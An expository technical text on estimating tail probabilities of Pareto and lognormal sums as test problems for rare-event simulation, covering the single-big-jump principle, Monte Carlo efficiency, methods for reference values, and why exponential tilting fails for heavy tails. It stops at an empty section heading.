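# Heavy-Tailed Sums as Test Problems for Rare-Event Estimation

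## Heavy tails, light tails and the cost of estimating a rare event

Rare-event estimation is the branch of simulation that deals with probabilities too small to measure by running a model many times and counting how often the event occurs. Insurers want to know the chance that a year's claims exhaust their reserves, network engineers the chance that a buffer overflows, and makers of autonomous vehicles the chance of a crash. Since 2024, researchers have asked the same kind of question about language models, whose worst outputs may be too rare to find with any feasible amount of sampling. None of these users can check an estimate of, say, three in a billion by waiting for the event to happen.

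One long-standing test problem avoids this. The task is to estimate P(X1 + ... + Xn > u), the probability that the sum of a fixed number n of independent random variables exceeds a threshold u. The variables all have the same distribution, either Pareto (whose tail falls like a power of x) or lognormal (the exponential of a normal variable), and u is high enough to make the probability one in a million or one in a billion. Other numerical methods give an accurate value for comparison. Exponential tilting, the standard simulation method for rare events, samples from the original density multiplied by exp(θx), but no positive θ gives a valid density for these variables. Asmussen, Binswanger and Højgaard (2000), in *Rare events simulation for heavy-tailed distributions*, call the method "intrinsically impossible" in this setting.

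### Tail classes

The tail of a distribution is the function P(X > x) for large x, and the exponential distribution marks the border between the two main types. X is light-tailed if E[exp(θX)] is finite for some θ > 0, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every θ > 0. If P(X > x) ≤ C exp(-μx) for some C, μ > 0, the expectation is finite for every θ between 0 and μ. Conversely, if the expectation is finite for some θ > 0, Markov's inequality gives P(X > x) ≤ E[exp(θX)] exp(-θx). A tail is therefore heavy exactly when no decaying exponential bounds it. Nair, Wierman and Zwart point out in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that Chernoff bounds and the other tools that rely on E[exp(θX)] do not apply to heavy-tailed variables.

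Two narrower classes matter for sums. A distribution on the positive numbers is subexponential if

P(X1 + ... + Xn > u) / P(X1 > u) → n as u → ∞.

Chistyakov introduced the class in 1964 and proved that checking n = 2 is enough. A distribution is regularly varying with tail index α if P(X > x) = L(x) x^(-α), where L changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) → 1 for every t > 0. Far out in such a tail, doubling the threshold divides the probability by about 2^α. Every regularly varying distribution is subexponential, and every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed. Neither converse holds, though Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, describe the heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential as "distinctly pathological".

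| Distribution | Tail P(X > x) for large x | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (standard) | about exp(-x²/2) / (x√(2π)) | light |
| Weibull, shape k > 1 | exp(-x^k) | light |
| Exponential (Weibull with k = 1) | exp(-x) | light, at the border |
| Weibull, shape k < 1 | exp(-x^k) | heavy, subexponential |
| Lognormal (standard) | about exp(-(ln x)²/2) / (ln x · √(2π)) | heavy, subexponential |
| Pareto | (κ/(x + κ))^α | heavy, subexponential, regularly varying |

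The lognormal is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite. Some fields use "heavy-tailed" to mean "infinite variance", which would group the lognormal with the Gaussian. A Pareto variable has infinite moments from order α upwards, so its variance is infinite when α ≤ 2. Simple operations can turn light-tailed variables into heavy-tailed ones. Exponentiating a normal variable gives a lognormal one, and exponentiating an exponential variable gives a Pareto. Foss and colleagues show that the product of two independent exponentials is heavy-tailed, and so is the product of three independent normals.

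### One big jump or several moderate ones

In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman asks his audience to imagine polling 50 students on their heights and Instagram follower counts. The heights total about 300 feet, probably because many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The follower counts total 1,025,000, probably because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first explanation a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe. The second is more usually called the principle of a single big jump, under which a heavy-tailed sum becomes very large because one summand does, while the others stay ordinary.

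Arithmetic with two summands shows where the difference comes from. Let X1 and X2 be independent standard normal variables and let u = 6. Each exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so both do with probability 1.8 × 10^-6. The chance that one or the other exceeds 6 is only 2.0 × 10^-9, some 900 times smaller. For general u, and up to slowly changing factors, the even split has probability exp(-u²/8) squared, or exp(-u²/4), against exp(-u²/2) for the single jump. (The whole probability P(X1 + X2 > 6) is 1.1 × 10^-5, because uneven splits such as 2.5 and 3.7 count as well, but it falls at the same rate exp(-u²/4).)

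If both variables instead have the Pareto tail 1/(1 + x), with α = 1, and u is two million, each variable exceeds one million with probability about 10^-6, so both do with probability about 10^-12. The probability that at least one exceeds two million is about 10^-6. A single jump is therefore about a million times likelier than an even split, and this ratio grows roughly as u/2. Exponential variables are the boundary case. For them, exp(-u/2) squared equals exp(-u), so the probabilities of the two routes decay at the same exponential rate.

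Foss and colleagues make the contrast exact for two Weibull variables with tail exp(-x^k) whose sum equals d. The share z = X1/d that belongs to the first variable then has a density proportional to

[z(1 - z)]^(k-1) exp(-d^k (z^k + (1 - z)^k)).

When k < 1, the quantity z^k + (1 - z)^k is smallest at z = 0 and z = 1, so as d grows the share settles near 0 half the time and near 1 the other half. When k > 1, the minimum lies at z = 1/2, so both variables contribute equally. At k = 1 the density is flat, so every division of the total is equally likely.

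For regularly varying tails, there is a short proof that P(X1 + X2 > u)/P(X > u) tends to 2. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, split the event X1 + X2 > u into three parts, where X1 is at most u/2, X2 is at most u/2, or both exceed u/2. With the tail 1/(1 + x), the probability of the last part divided by P(X > u) is (1 + u)/(1 + u/2)², which shrinks like 4/u. In each of the other parts, the smaller variable stays at a typical size and the larger one makes up the difference. Lowering a very high threshold by a typical amount hardly changes a Pareto tail, so the probability of each of these parts divided by P(X > u) tends to 1.

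*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) finds that some authors link the phrase "single big jump" to subexponential distributions, while others use it whenever one variable dominates. It also proves that one variable can dominate outside the heavy-tailed class. The difference in usage does not matter for Pareto and lognormal sums, since both usages apply. A more practical limitation is that n P(X1 > u) is correct only as u → ∞, so the theorem gives the shape of the rare event but no error bound at a particular threshold.

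### The price of counting

Crude Monte Carlo draws samples from the original distribution and counts how often the event occurs. One draw yields the indicator Z, equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and its variance p(1 - p), so its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the probability, is

√(p(1 - p)) / p = √((1 - p)/p) ≈ 1/√p.

Averaging N independent draws divides the relative error of a single draw, about 1/√p, by √N. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes about N = 100/p draws, which is a hundred million when p = 10^-6 and a hundred billion when p = 10^-9. In both cases, the event occurs about a hundred times in the sample.

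Ten per cent here is one standard deviation, so roughly a third of such runs will miss by more. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, use Chebyshev's inequality to turn the relative error into a guarantee. Their bound requires about 2,000/p draws to keep the chance of missing by more than 10% below 5%. This is more draws than necessary, but the number needed also grows in proportion to 1/p. With far too few draws, crude Monte Carlo usually returns zero. At p = 10^-6, for example, 100,000 draws produce no occurrence about 90% of the time.

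Whether this many draws is practical depends on how long each one takes. A computer that generates a million sums per second finishes the hundred million draws in under two minutes and the hundred billion in about 28 hours. If each draw is a simulation that takes a second, the same numbers of draws take three years and three thousand years. Sums of a few random variables are thus fast enough to simulate that brute force can confirm other methods' estimates at probabilities of one in a million, which is seldom possible for the systems that people worry about.

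### Degrees of efficiency

A better estimator replaces the indicator by some other random quantity Z with the same mean p. Researchers grade such estimators by what happens to the variance as u rises and p falls to zero. The weakest of the three usual grades is logarithmic efficiency:

log E[Z²] / log p → 2, or equivalently Var(Z) / p^(2-ε) → 0 for every ε > 0.

The limit 2 is the best possible because E[Z²] is never smaller than p². For crude Monte Carlo, Z² = Z, so E[Z²] = p and the ratio is 1. Under logarithmic efficiency, the relative error can grow, but more slowly than every negative power of p. Bounded relative error is a stronger condition, which requires √Var(Z) / p to stay below some constant however rare the event, so a fixed number of draws gives a fixed relative accuracy. Vanishing relative error is stronger still. It requires √Var(Z) / p → 0, so rarer events need fewer draws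 for the same relative accuracy.

Rojas-Nandayapa, in *A Review of Conditional Rare Event Simulation for Tail Probabilities*, sees no substantial practical difference between the first two grades, and a recent example supports this view. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study a logarithmically efficient method for systems with small Gaussian noise of strength ε and show that its relative error grows like ε^(-1/4). In their two-variable test system, lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 reduces the probability from 1.2 × 10^-3 to 5.0 × 10^-203. Over that range, the rate implies that the relative error roughly triples, which requires about ten times as many draws for the same precision. But the definition of logarithmic efficiency does not guarantee such slow growth. It also allows a squared relative error of exp(√|ln p|), which is about 95 at p = 10^-9, so one must know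 the growth rate as well as the grade to estimate how many draws a run needs.

Vanishing relative error, the strongest standard of efficiency, is more common among estimators for heavy-tailed distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) repeats Botev's observation that estimators for light-tailed distributions seldom achieve it. Li and colleagues do achieve it, for a localised version of a new sampler that follows the curvature of the event's boundary. For subexponential summands, *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) already cited a standard estimator with this property. Heavy-tailed sums therefore defeat one method but are not hard for every method, so an estimator's poor performance on them cannot be attributed to the lack of a good solution.

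### Two ways to reduce the variance

Importance sampling draws from a different density q, under which the event is common, and weights each draw that lands in the event by the likelihood ratio L = f/q, where f is the original density. The average is unbiased as long as q is positive wherever f is positive on the event. The second moment of the estimator is the expectation of L over the event under f, so q should make L small throughout the event. The ideal q is the original distribution conditional on the event. L then equals the event's probability p throughout the event and the variance is zero, but computing L requires already knowing p.

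A bad choice of q can do worse than counting. Suppose f is the Pareto density (1 + x)^(-2) and q is the exponential density λ exp(-λx). The mean of L² under q is then the integral of f²/q. The integrand is proportional to exp(λx)/(1 + x)^4, so the integral diverges for every λ > 0, and the estimator has infinite variance even though it is unbiased.

Conditional Monte Carlo keeps the original distribution and simulates only part of the randomness. With two summands, one can draw X1 and record the exact probability P(X2 > u - X1), instead of also drawing X2 and recording 1 if the sum exceeds u and 0 otherwise. In general, the method replaces the indicator of the event with its conditional expectation given the simulated part. By the law of total variance, the indicator's variance equals the variance of that conditional expectation plus a nonnegative term, so the replacement never raises the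 variance. Whether the reduction is large enough to be useful depends on which part one simulates.

### The use of a known answer

Simulation users usually judge the accuracy of an estimate by its error bar, which is calculated from the spread of the samples. The error bar is least reliable for rare events, where users most need it. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, observe that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the probability, and that even bounded relative error does not ensure a reliable estimate of that variance. Suppose a third of the probability p comes from a region that the sampling distribution visits once in ten million draws. A run of 100,000 draws will miss that region 99 times in 100. The estimate will then be a third too low, with a narrow error bar around the wrong value. The user can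 detect the error only by comparing the estimate with a reference probability, an accurate value from another source.

Testers who know how a method can fail can choose a problem that targets one of its assumptions, which a reference value alone does not let them do. Many procedures measure the part of a distribution that ordinary sampling can reach and extrapolate from there. The tail 1/(1 + x) is again a useful example. It falls to 10^-2 at x = 99 and 10^-3 at x = 999. Someone who assumes an exponential tail will expect it to fall by another factor of ten every 900 units, and so will estimate P(X > 3699) as one in a million. The true value is 1/3700, about 270 times higher. The same extrapolation would have been exact on exponential data, and no number of light-tailed test cases would have revealed the error.

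## How the tail probabilities of Pareto and lognormal sums are known

No single method gives an accurate value of P(X1 + ... + Xn > u) for every distribution, number of summands and threshold. The oldest method is a one-line formula that becomes exact only as u → ∞. Later methods use exact integrals, numerical integration and correction terms, and each works in part of the range. Before scoring an estimator, a tester has to find out which method is reliable at the probability being estimated.

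### The first-order rule

The rule replaces P(X1 + ... + Xn > u) by n P(X1 > u), the limit that defines Chistyakov's subexponential class. Rojas-Nandayapa connects it with the largest summand, which exceeds u with probability

1 - (1 - P(X1 > u))^n ≈ n P(X1 > u).

If the summands are positive, the sum exceeds u whenever the largest of them does, so the rule is always too low, apart from the tiny error in this approximation. The size of the underestimate depends on the distribution.

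For two independent variables with tail 1/(1 + x), the exact answer takes a few lines. The density is 1/(1 + x)². Either X1 exceeds u by itself, or X1 takes some value x below u and X2 exceeds u - x:

P(S > u) = 1/(1 + u) + ∫₀ᵘ dx / [(1 + x)² (1 + u - x)].

With a = 1 + x and c = u + 2, the integrand becomes 1/(a²(c - a)), which splits into

1/(c a²) + 1/(c² a) + 1/(c² (c - a)).

Integrating from a = 1 to a = u + 1 gives u/((u + 1)(u + 2)) for the term in 1/a², and ln(1 + u)/(u + 2)² for each of the others. Adding 1/(1 + u) and simplifying gives

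P(S > u) = 2/(u + 2) + 2 ln(1 + u)/(u + 2)².

At u = 98 the exact tail probability is 0.0200 + 0.0009 = 0.0209. The first-order rule gives 2/99 = 0.0202, which is 3.4% too low. At u = 999,998 the exact value is 2.00003 × 10^-6, and the rule is only 0.0013% too low. The relative shortfall is roughly (ln u - 1)/u, so the rule could serve as the reference value for probabilities of one in a million or below.

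Lognormal sums are much less forgiving, as the table shows.

| Sum | Threshold u | First-order rule | Accurate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Pareto, tail 1/(1 + x) | 98 | 0.0202 | 0.0209 |
| 2 Pareto, tail 1/(1 + x) | 999,998 | 2.00000 × 10^-6 | 2.00003 × 10^-6 |
| 2 standard lognormals | 133 | 1.01 × 10^-6 | 1.08 × 10^-6 |
| 10 standard lognormals | 181 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | about 1.6 × 10^-6 |
| 10 lognormals, log-variance 0.1 | 16 | 9 × 10^-18 | at least 1.3 × 10^-6 |

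With two standard lognormals, numerical integration gives a value 7% above the rule. With ten, the nine smaller summands together contribute about 15 on average, so the largest needs to reach only about 166 instead of 181, which raises the probability by about 60%.

In the last row, the normal variables Y1, ..., Y10 inside the exponentials have variance 0.1 instead of 1. A lower bound on the tail probability shows that the rule fails here. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the sum is at least 10 exp((Y1 + ... + Y10)/10). The average of the ten normals has standard deviation 0.1, so the sum exceeds 16 with at least the probability that a standard normal exceeds ln(1.6)/0.1 = 4.70, which is 1.3 × 10^-6. The rule uses the probability that a single normal variable lies 8.77 standard deviations above its mean, and its estimate is more than a hundred billion times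 too small. The limit theorem still holds because these variables are subexponential, but it becomes accurate only at thresholds far beyond any that a tester would use.

### Exact formulas for Pareto sums

Pareto sums with more than two terms also have exact formulas. Kratz (2013) collects several in *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations*, a study of extreme financial losses. For a tail index α between 0 and 2, other than 1, a series published by Brennan and colleagues in 1968 and by Blum in 1970 gives the density of the sum in inverse powers of x. Blum warned of computational difficulties when the sum has many terms, and for certain ranges of x and α. In an early engineering use, the RAND report *On the Sums of Independently Distributed Pareto Variates* applies the Pareto density to detecting radar signals of unknown frequency.

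When α is a whole number, inverting the Laplace transform gives the density as a single integral. According to the documentation of *paretoconv*, an R-universe package for Pareto sums, this case is due to a 2006 paper by Colin Ramsay. In Kratz's version, with the Pareto scale set to 1, the integrand depends on t, the point where the density is evaluated, only through the factor exp(-(1 + t/n)v), where v is the integration variable. This factor decays faster as t increases, so the far tail presents no special difficulty. The rest of the integrand is a sum of terms with alternating signs, and the number of terms grows with n, so rounding errors are more of a concern for long sums than for high thresholds. *The Distribution of Sums of I.I.D. Pareto Random Variables* (Ramsay, 2008) covers the remaining values of α, also with a non-oscillating integrand, and compares the results with simulation.

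These formulas are easy to overlook. Nadarajah, Zhang and Pogány (2017), in *On sums of independent generalized Pareto random variables*, call the exact distribution "a longstanding open problem", although they cite Ramsay's papers. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) says that nobody has yet found the distribution of a Pareto sum. That is fair if the answer must be a formula without integrals or infinite series, but an integral that a computer can evaluate to ten digits is just as good for a reference value.

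### Convolution and Fourier inversion

Numerical methods do not need a formula for the particular distribution. For two summands, a single integral of a density times a tail probability is enough, as in the Pareto derivation above. For more summands, one can add the variables one at a time, each time computing a convolution, the integral that combines the density of the sum so far with the density of the next variable. Every quantity in this integral is positive, so small tail values keep their relative accuracy. Kratz finds that this approach can give good results but is slow for large n and large x.

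Computation is slowest for the heaviest tails, because an evenly spaced grid has to extend to the threshold, and the threshold for a given probability is larger when the tails are heavier. For two standard lognormals, a probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold of about 450, so a grid with spacing 0.01 needs 45,000 points. For two Pareto variables with α = 1, the threshold is about two billion, and the same spacing would need 200 billion points. Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012), in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*, report that the fast Fourier transform and Panjer's recursion, an algorithm for total insurance claims, also need more computation as the tails become heavier and eventually become impractical.

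Fourier inversion needs no grid of this kind. It uses the characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], which is finite for every distribution because exp(itX) always has absolute value 1. Nadarajah and colleagues work out φ for Pareto variables and obtain a formula which, for n identical summands, reads

P(S > u) = 1/2 + (1/π) ∫₀^∞ Im[φ(t)^n exp(-iut)] dt / t.

At a high threshold, the integral has to cancel almost all of the 1/2. If P is 10^-9 and the answer should be right to 1%, the integral must be correct to 10^-11. The factor exp(-iut) also oscillates faster as u grows. Arbitrary-precision software removes the rounding problem but takes longer to run. Nadarajah and colleagues found the running times manageable up to n = 10, but they timed the formula only at u = 1, below the mean of a single summand, so their timings are weak evidence about rare events. For α = 2, *Statistical Consequences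 of Fat Tails* reports 45 seconds for the density of a two-term sum and up to 24 hours for fifty terms, and uses simulation for its plots instead.

### Correcting for the ordinary summands

The first-order rule leaves out the contribution of the ordinary summands, and several methods add it back. Hernández and colleagues fix the probability and find the matching threshold. They start from the threshold that the largest summand alone exceeds with that probability. They then add the mean contribution of the other n - 1 summands, given that none of them exceeds the starting threshold, and further terms that depend on the variance and higher moments.

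For the two-variable Pareto sum, a few terms are enough to approximate the threshold closely. At a probability of 0.020919, the true threshold is 98. The largest summand alone gives 94.10, an error of 4%. The average of the other summand, cut off at 94.10, adds 3.60 and brings the estimate to 97.71, an error of 0.3%. The next term adds 0.32, for a total of 98.03 and an error of 0.03%. The average must be cut off because this Pareto variable has an infinite mean, which would make the correction infinite.

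Hernández and colleagues found that adding terms improves the estimates up to some order and then makes them worse, which suggests that the series does not converge. Someone using it for a reference value needs an independent check to know how many terms to use.

Zaliapin, Kagan and Schoenberg (2005), in *Approximating the Distribution of Pareto Sums*, studied sums with α between 1/2 and 2, partly for use in seismology. As Kratz describes their method, it treats the two largest summands separately and approximates the sum of the rest by a normal variable. The remaining terms all have finite variance if α exceeds 2/3. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they are not. Kratz drops this assumption and removes enough of the largest terms for the others to have finite fourth moments, because the normal approximation converges slowly without them. This means removing one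 term for α between 2 and 4 and three for α just above 1.

### Approximations for lognormal sums

No closed formula is known for the density of the sum of even two independent lognormals. Engineers have long used the Fenton–Wilkinson method, which replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. For two standard lognormals, it gives a probability of 1.8 × 10^-7 that the sum exceeds u = 133, about a sixth of the accurate value. The matched lognormal has a log-variance of 0.62, while each summand has a log-variance of 1, so its tail falls too fast and the relative error grows with the threshold.

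Asmussen, Goffard and Laub (2016), in *Orthonormal polynomial expansions and lognormal sum densities*, refine such approximations with a series. They multiply a simple reference density by a sum of polynomials whose coefficients come from the moments of the quantity being approximated. They prove that a lognormal, the obvious reference density, is unsafe because other distributions have all the same moments and polynomials cannot be used to distinguish them. In one of their examples, the series converges to the wrong density, so checking whether successive approximations agree would not reveal the error.

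They therefore use a normal reference density for the logarithm of the sum, or multiply the sum's density by exp(-θx), with θ > 0, and use a gamma reference density for the product. The factor makes the tail light, and they divide it out at the end. Both versions can fit the centre of the distribution well, but neither is a good source of reference values for rare events. With the settings in their tests, θ = 1 and a gamma scale near 0.5, the gamma version with finitely many terms is a polynomial times roughly exp(-x), so it approximates a heavy-tailed density with a light-tailed one.

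Asmussen and colleagues do not test the series in the far tail either. They compare it with numerical integration for two to four summands and measure the error only between zero and the mean of the sum. They consider this region the hardest to approximate, since theory already justifies a single lognormal for the right tail. In another test, they use a sum of ten lognormals with log-variance 0.1 and judge the result only by plotting the densities. This sum is the last case in the table above, where the single-lognormal theory is off by eleven orders of magnitude at a probability of one in a million. For a few lognormal summands, direct numerical integration of the tail is safer.

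### Where the single jump takes over

The ten-lognormal sum fails because many moderate contributions are still a likelier route to the threshold than one large one. For regularly varying summands, a theorem of Nagaev from 1979 describes how the two routes combine. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, state it for summands with mean zero, tail index α > 2 and slightly more than a finite second moment. If the variance is 1, then as n grows and for thresholds x of at least √n,

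P(X1 + ... + Xn > x) ≈ P(Z > x/√n) + n P(X1 > x),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The normal term covers the collective route and the other term covers the single big jump. The normal term falls much faster, so the jump always wins in the end. The changeover happens near x = √((α - 2) n ln n). Beyond any larger multiple of √(n ln n), the first-order rule alone is uniformly accurate as n → ∞, as *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk* (2026) restates Nagaev's result.

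The table shows where this happens for the symmetric density (α/2)(1 + |x|)^(-1-α). The variance of this density is 2/((α - 1)(α - 2)), which is 1 for α = 3 and 0.1 for α = 6. The table gives both parts of the formula, with the threshold in standard deviations of the sum.

| Threshold | Normal term | Jump term, α = 3, n = 100 | Jump term, α = 6, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^-3 | 1.7 × 10^-3 | 6.4 × 10^-9 |
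| 4.75 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 4.4 × 10^-4 | 4.2 × 10^-10 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10^-10 | 2.2 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-10 |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10^-12 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 4.1 × 10^-11 |

For α = 3, the Gaussian and single-jump terms are equal at 2.9 standard deviations, and the sum behaves as the single-jump principle predicts at any probability below about one in a thousand. For α = 6, the terms are equal only at 6.4 standard deviations. At a probability of one in a million, the jump contributes only about one part in 2,400 of that probability, so the sum is practically Gaussian at that level even though its tail is heavy. Extrapolating the Gaussian fit to 7 standard deviations, however, would underestimate the probability by a factor of more than 30.

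Kratz shows the same effect in stock returns. The heavy tail of the S&P 500 index is visible in daily data but can be invisible in monthly or yearly returns, although adding up returns doesn't change the tail index. When α is below 2, by contrast, the variance is infinite and the sum has no Gaussian stage. Berger and colleagues note that large deviations then always come from one jump.

For finite n, Nagaev's formula is least dependable near the changeover, where both routes matter. Burov (2026), in *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, offers a better approximation for densities with finite variance. It keeps one summand exact and replaces the other n - 1 with a normal variable that has the same mean and variance as their sum. Adding up the n choices of exact summand counts the Gaussian centre n times, so Burov subtracts it n - 1 times. The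 calculation needs one convolution.

Burov tests this on sums of 50 variables with density exp(-√|x|)/4, whose tail is heavy but lighter than any power. The first-order rule, applied to the density, is far off over much of the range. At x = 500, or 6.5 standard deviations, a tail correction by Bassanoni and Hamdi that Burov uses for comparison multiplies the first-order density by (1 + 15/x)^49, or about 4. Burov's approximation follows the exact curve through the centre, the tail and the changeover between them. Its errors are largest at the changeover, where more than one unusually large summand can contribute, and become pronounced at n = 500. Keeping two summands exact reduces these errors. The approximation also works for the case in the table with α = 3 and n = 100, where the remaining errors are again at the changeover.

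### Choosing a test case

A tester first has to decide whether the sum should reach the threshold through one large summand or through several smaller ones. For positive summands, a simple diagnostic is the first-order rule divided by the reference probability, which is very nearly the chance that one summand exceeds the threshold by itself, given that the sum does. This ratio is 0.93 for the two standard lognormals at u = 133, about 0.6 for the ten, and less than 10^-11 for the ten with log-variance 0.1. All three lognormal sums exceed their thresholds with probability about one in a million, but an estimator built around a single big jump should do well on the first and may fail on the last. A published test that gives only the name of the distribution omits this difference.

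Sums with small n and large spread are best for testing for a single big jump. Two to four lognormals with a log-variance of 1 or more are suitable, as are Pareto variables with α below 2. These choices also make the reference easier to compute. A sum near the changeover is a harder test of extrapolation, because the samples a method can practically draw come from one regime and the target lies in the other. The sum with α = 6 and n = 10,000 is such a case, but Nagaev's two terms are not accurate enough to serve as its reference, which has to come from numerical convolution or inversion.

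Testers should choose thresholds to match target probabilities, rather than using round numbers or multiples of the standard deviation, which does not exist for α ≤ 2. For the sum of two variables, each with tail 1/(1 + x), thresholds of about 2,000, two million and two billion give probabilities of one in a thousand, a million and a billion. Crude Monte Carlo can check the first two probabilities but not the third, and those two checks will usually reveal a programming error in the reference calculation.

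A reference value for a probability near one in a billion needs two computations with different sources of error. Running the same Fourier integral in two programs is not enough if both lose the same digits to cancellation. Numerical integration and conditional Monte Carlo make a better pair, since numerical integration has no sampling error and conditional Monte Carlo uses no grid. For dependent summands, *Tail approximations for sums of dependent regularly varying random variables* (Cossette, Marceau and colleagues, 2018) pairs conditional Monte Carlo with deterministic upper and lower bounds, which work best when n is fairly small. For checking code on longer sums, *Risks aggregation in multivariate dependent Pareto distributions* (2015) gives a dependent Pareto model whose sum has a closed-form density for every n.

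The reference value should also be much more accurate than the estimators it is used to test. The first-order rule, for example, is 7% too low for two standard lognormals. Compared with that value, an unbiased estimator with a 1% standard error will seem to be off by seven standard errors, and an estimator that leaves out the ordinary summands will seem to have no error.

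## Exponential tilting and its failure on heavy-tailed sums, 1976 to 2000

Exponential tilting makes every summand somewhat larger than usual. On a light-tailed sum, it can estimate a probability of a few in a hundred million from fewer than two thousand draws. The method suits sums that become large through several moderate contributions, but not through a single jump.

### The tilted density

Let each of the n summands have density f, and write M(θ) for E[exp(θX)]. Tilting replaces f by

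f_θ(x) = exp(θx) f(x) / M(θ).

A positive θ makes large values more likely. The new density often belongs to a familiar family. For example, Blanchet and Lam (2011) note in *Rare Event Simulation Techniques* that a standard normal variable becomes normal with mean θ and variance 1, and an exponential variable with rate 1 becomes exponential with rate 1 - θ.

The simulation draws all n summands independently from f_θ. It records 0 if their sum S is at most u, and otherwise records the likelihood ratio

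L = M(θ)^n exp(-θS).

When S > u, this weight is at most M(θ)^n exp(-θu), so a natural choice is the θ that minimizes this bound. Setting the derivative of the bound's logarithm to zero gives n M'(θ)/M(θ) = u. Since M'(θ)/M(θ) is the mean of one tilted summand, this θ makes the mean of the tilted sum equal to u. A large share of the sampled sums then exceed u, all with small weights.

The result also resembles the ideal sampling distribution, which is the original one conditional on the event. Under that distribution the first summand has density

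f(x) P(X2 + ... + Xn > u - x) / P(S > u).

If X1 = x, the other summands need to total only u - x for the sum to reach u. For light-tailed sums, this multiplies the probability of reaching u by roughly exp(θx) when x is small compared with u. The conditional density of X1 is therefore close to f(x) exp(θx), renormalised. *Efficient Simulation of Rare Events Involving Heavy Tailed Random Walks* (Juneja and Murthy, 2015) gives the exact version for a threshold u = na: as n grows, the ideal density of a single summand converges to the tilted density with mean a.

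### From sequential tests to large deviations

Importance sampling dates from the late 1940s, but Juneja and Murthy credit David Siegmund with the first provably efficient use of it for rare events with light tails. In *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests* (1976), Siegmund studied a statistical test that adds up observations until the total leaves an interval (a, b). When the total drifts downwards, it rarely leaves at the top, and Siegmund wanted to estimate the probability that it does.

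Siegmund's estimator tilts the observations so that they drift upwards. In general, the weight depends on both the final total and the number of observations, but for one tilt it depends only on the total. He proved that this tilt is asymptotically optimal as b grows. For example, if the observations are normal with mean -1/2 and variance 1, the optimal tilt changes the mean to +1/2. A path that leaves at the top with total s then has weight exp(-s), which is at most exp(-b).

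Later work placed the method within large-deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual average falls as the number of terms grows. Sadowsky (1996) recounts the main steps in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*. Siegmund showed that one tilt is better than all others. In 1990, Bucklew, Ney and Sadowsky showed that this tilt is also the only optimal choice among all samplers that draw the summands independently from a common distribution.

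These theorems let n grow with the threshold u, whereas the test problem fixes n and raises only u. In *Rare events simulation for heavy-tailed distributions*, Asmussen and colleagues report that tilting often works when n is fixed too, for instance when the tail behaves like exp(-δx) or exp(-δx²). They knew of no published proof but considered the variance calculation straightforward, and for two exponential variables it takes only a few lines.

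### Two exponential variables

Let X1 and X2 be exponential with rate 1 and let u = 20. Their sum has density s exp(-s), so the exact probability is

P(S > 20) = 21 exp(-20) ≈ 4.3 × 10^-8.

A mean of 20 for the sum requires a mean of 10 for each summand, which means a rate of 0.1 and θ = 0.9. Then M(θ) = 10 and L = 100 exp(-0.9 S). The tilted sum exceeds 20 in 41% of draws. The second moment of the estimator is the expectation of L over the event under the original density:

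100 ∫ s exp(-1.9 s) ds from 20 to ∞ ≈ 1,080 exp(-38).

Dividing the second moment by the squared probability, 441 exp(-40), gives 18.1, so the relative variance is about 17, compared with 2.3 × 10^7 for crude Monte Carlo. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 1,700 draws with tilting and 2.3 billion without.

The tilted density matches the ideal one only roughly, but closely enough to be useful. The ideal density, which is the density of X1 given that the sum exceeds 20, is flat at 1/21 from 0 to 20 and then falls exponentially. The tilted density starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.014 by x = 20, so it stays within a factor of four of the ideal density over that range.

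The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. At u = 40, the probability is 1.7 × 10^-16, and tilting to rate 0.05 gives a relative variance of about 36. The relative variance grows roughly in proportion to u, and so to the logarithm of 1/p. Tilting is therefore logarithmically efficient here, but it does not have bounded relative error.

### Why heavy tails rule it out

For Pareto and lognormal summands, M(θ) is infinite for every θ > 0, so the tilted density does not exist. The equation for the best θ, which sets the tilted mean equal to the threshold, therefore has no solution.

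A better normalisation would not help, because the single big jump gives the ideal distribution a different shape. Blanchet and Lam describe light-tailed large deviations as gradual and heavy-tailed ones as sudden. For two variables with tail 1/(1 + x) and a high threshold u, X1 under the ideal distribution is either an ordinary draw or the big jump, with equal chances. The kind of tilt that works for exponentials would instead make both summands moderately large.

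Suppose a simulator imitates such a tilt anyway and draws both Pareto variables from an exponential distribution with mean u/2. Let u be two million, so that the sum exceeds u with probability 10^-6. A draw with both summands at one million has weight 7 × 10^-12. A draw with one summand at two million and the other at 1 has weight 0.46, about 60 billion times as much. Almost all the probability comes from draws like the second, but a given summand falls below 10 only once in 100,000 draws. A run of 1,000 draws will typically return an estimate thousands of times too low.

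### Truncating first

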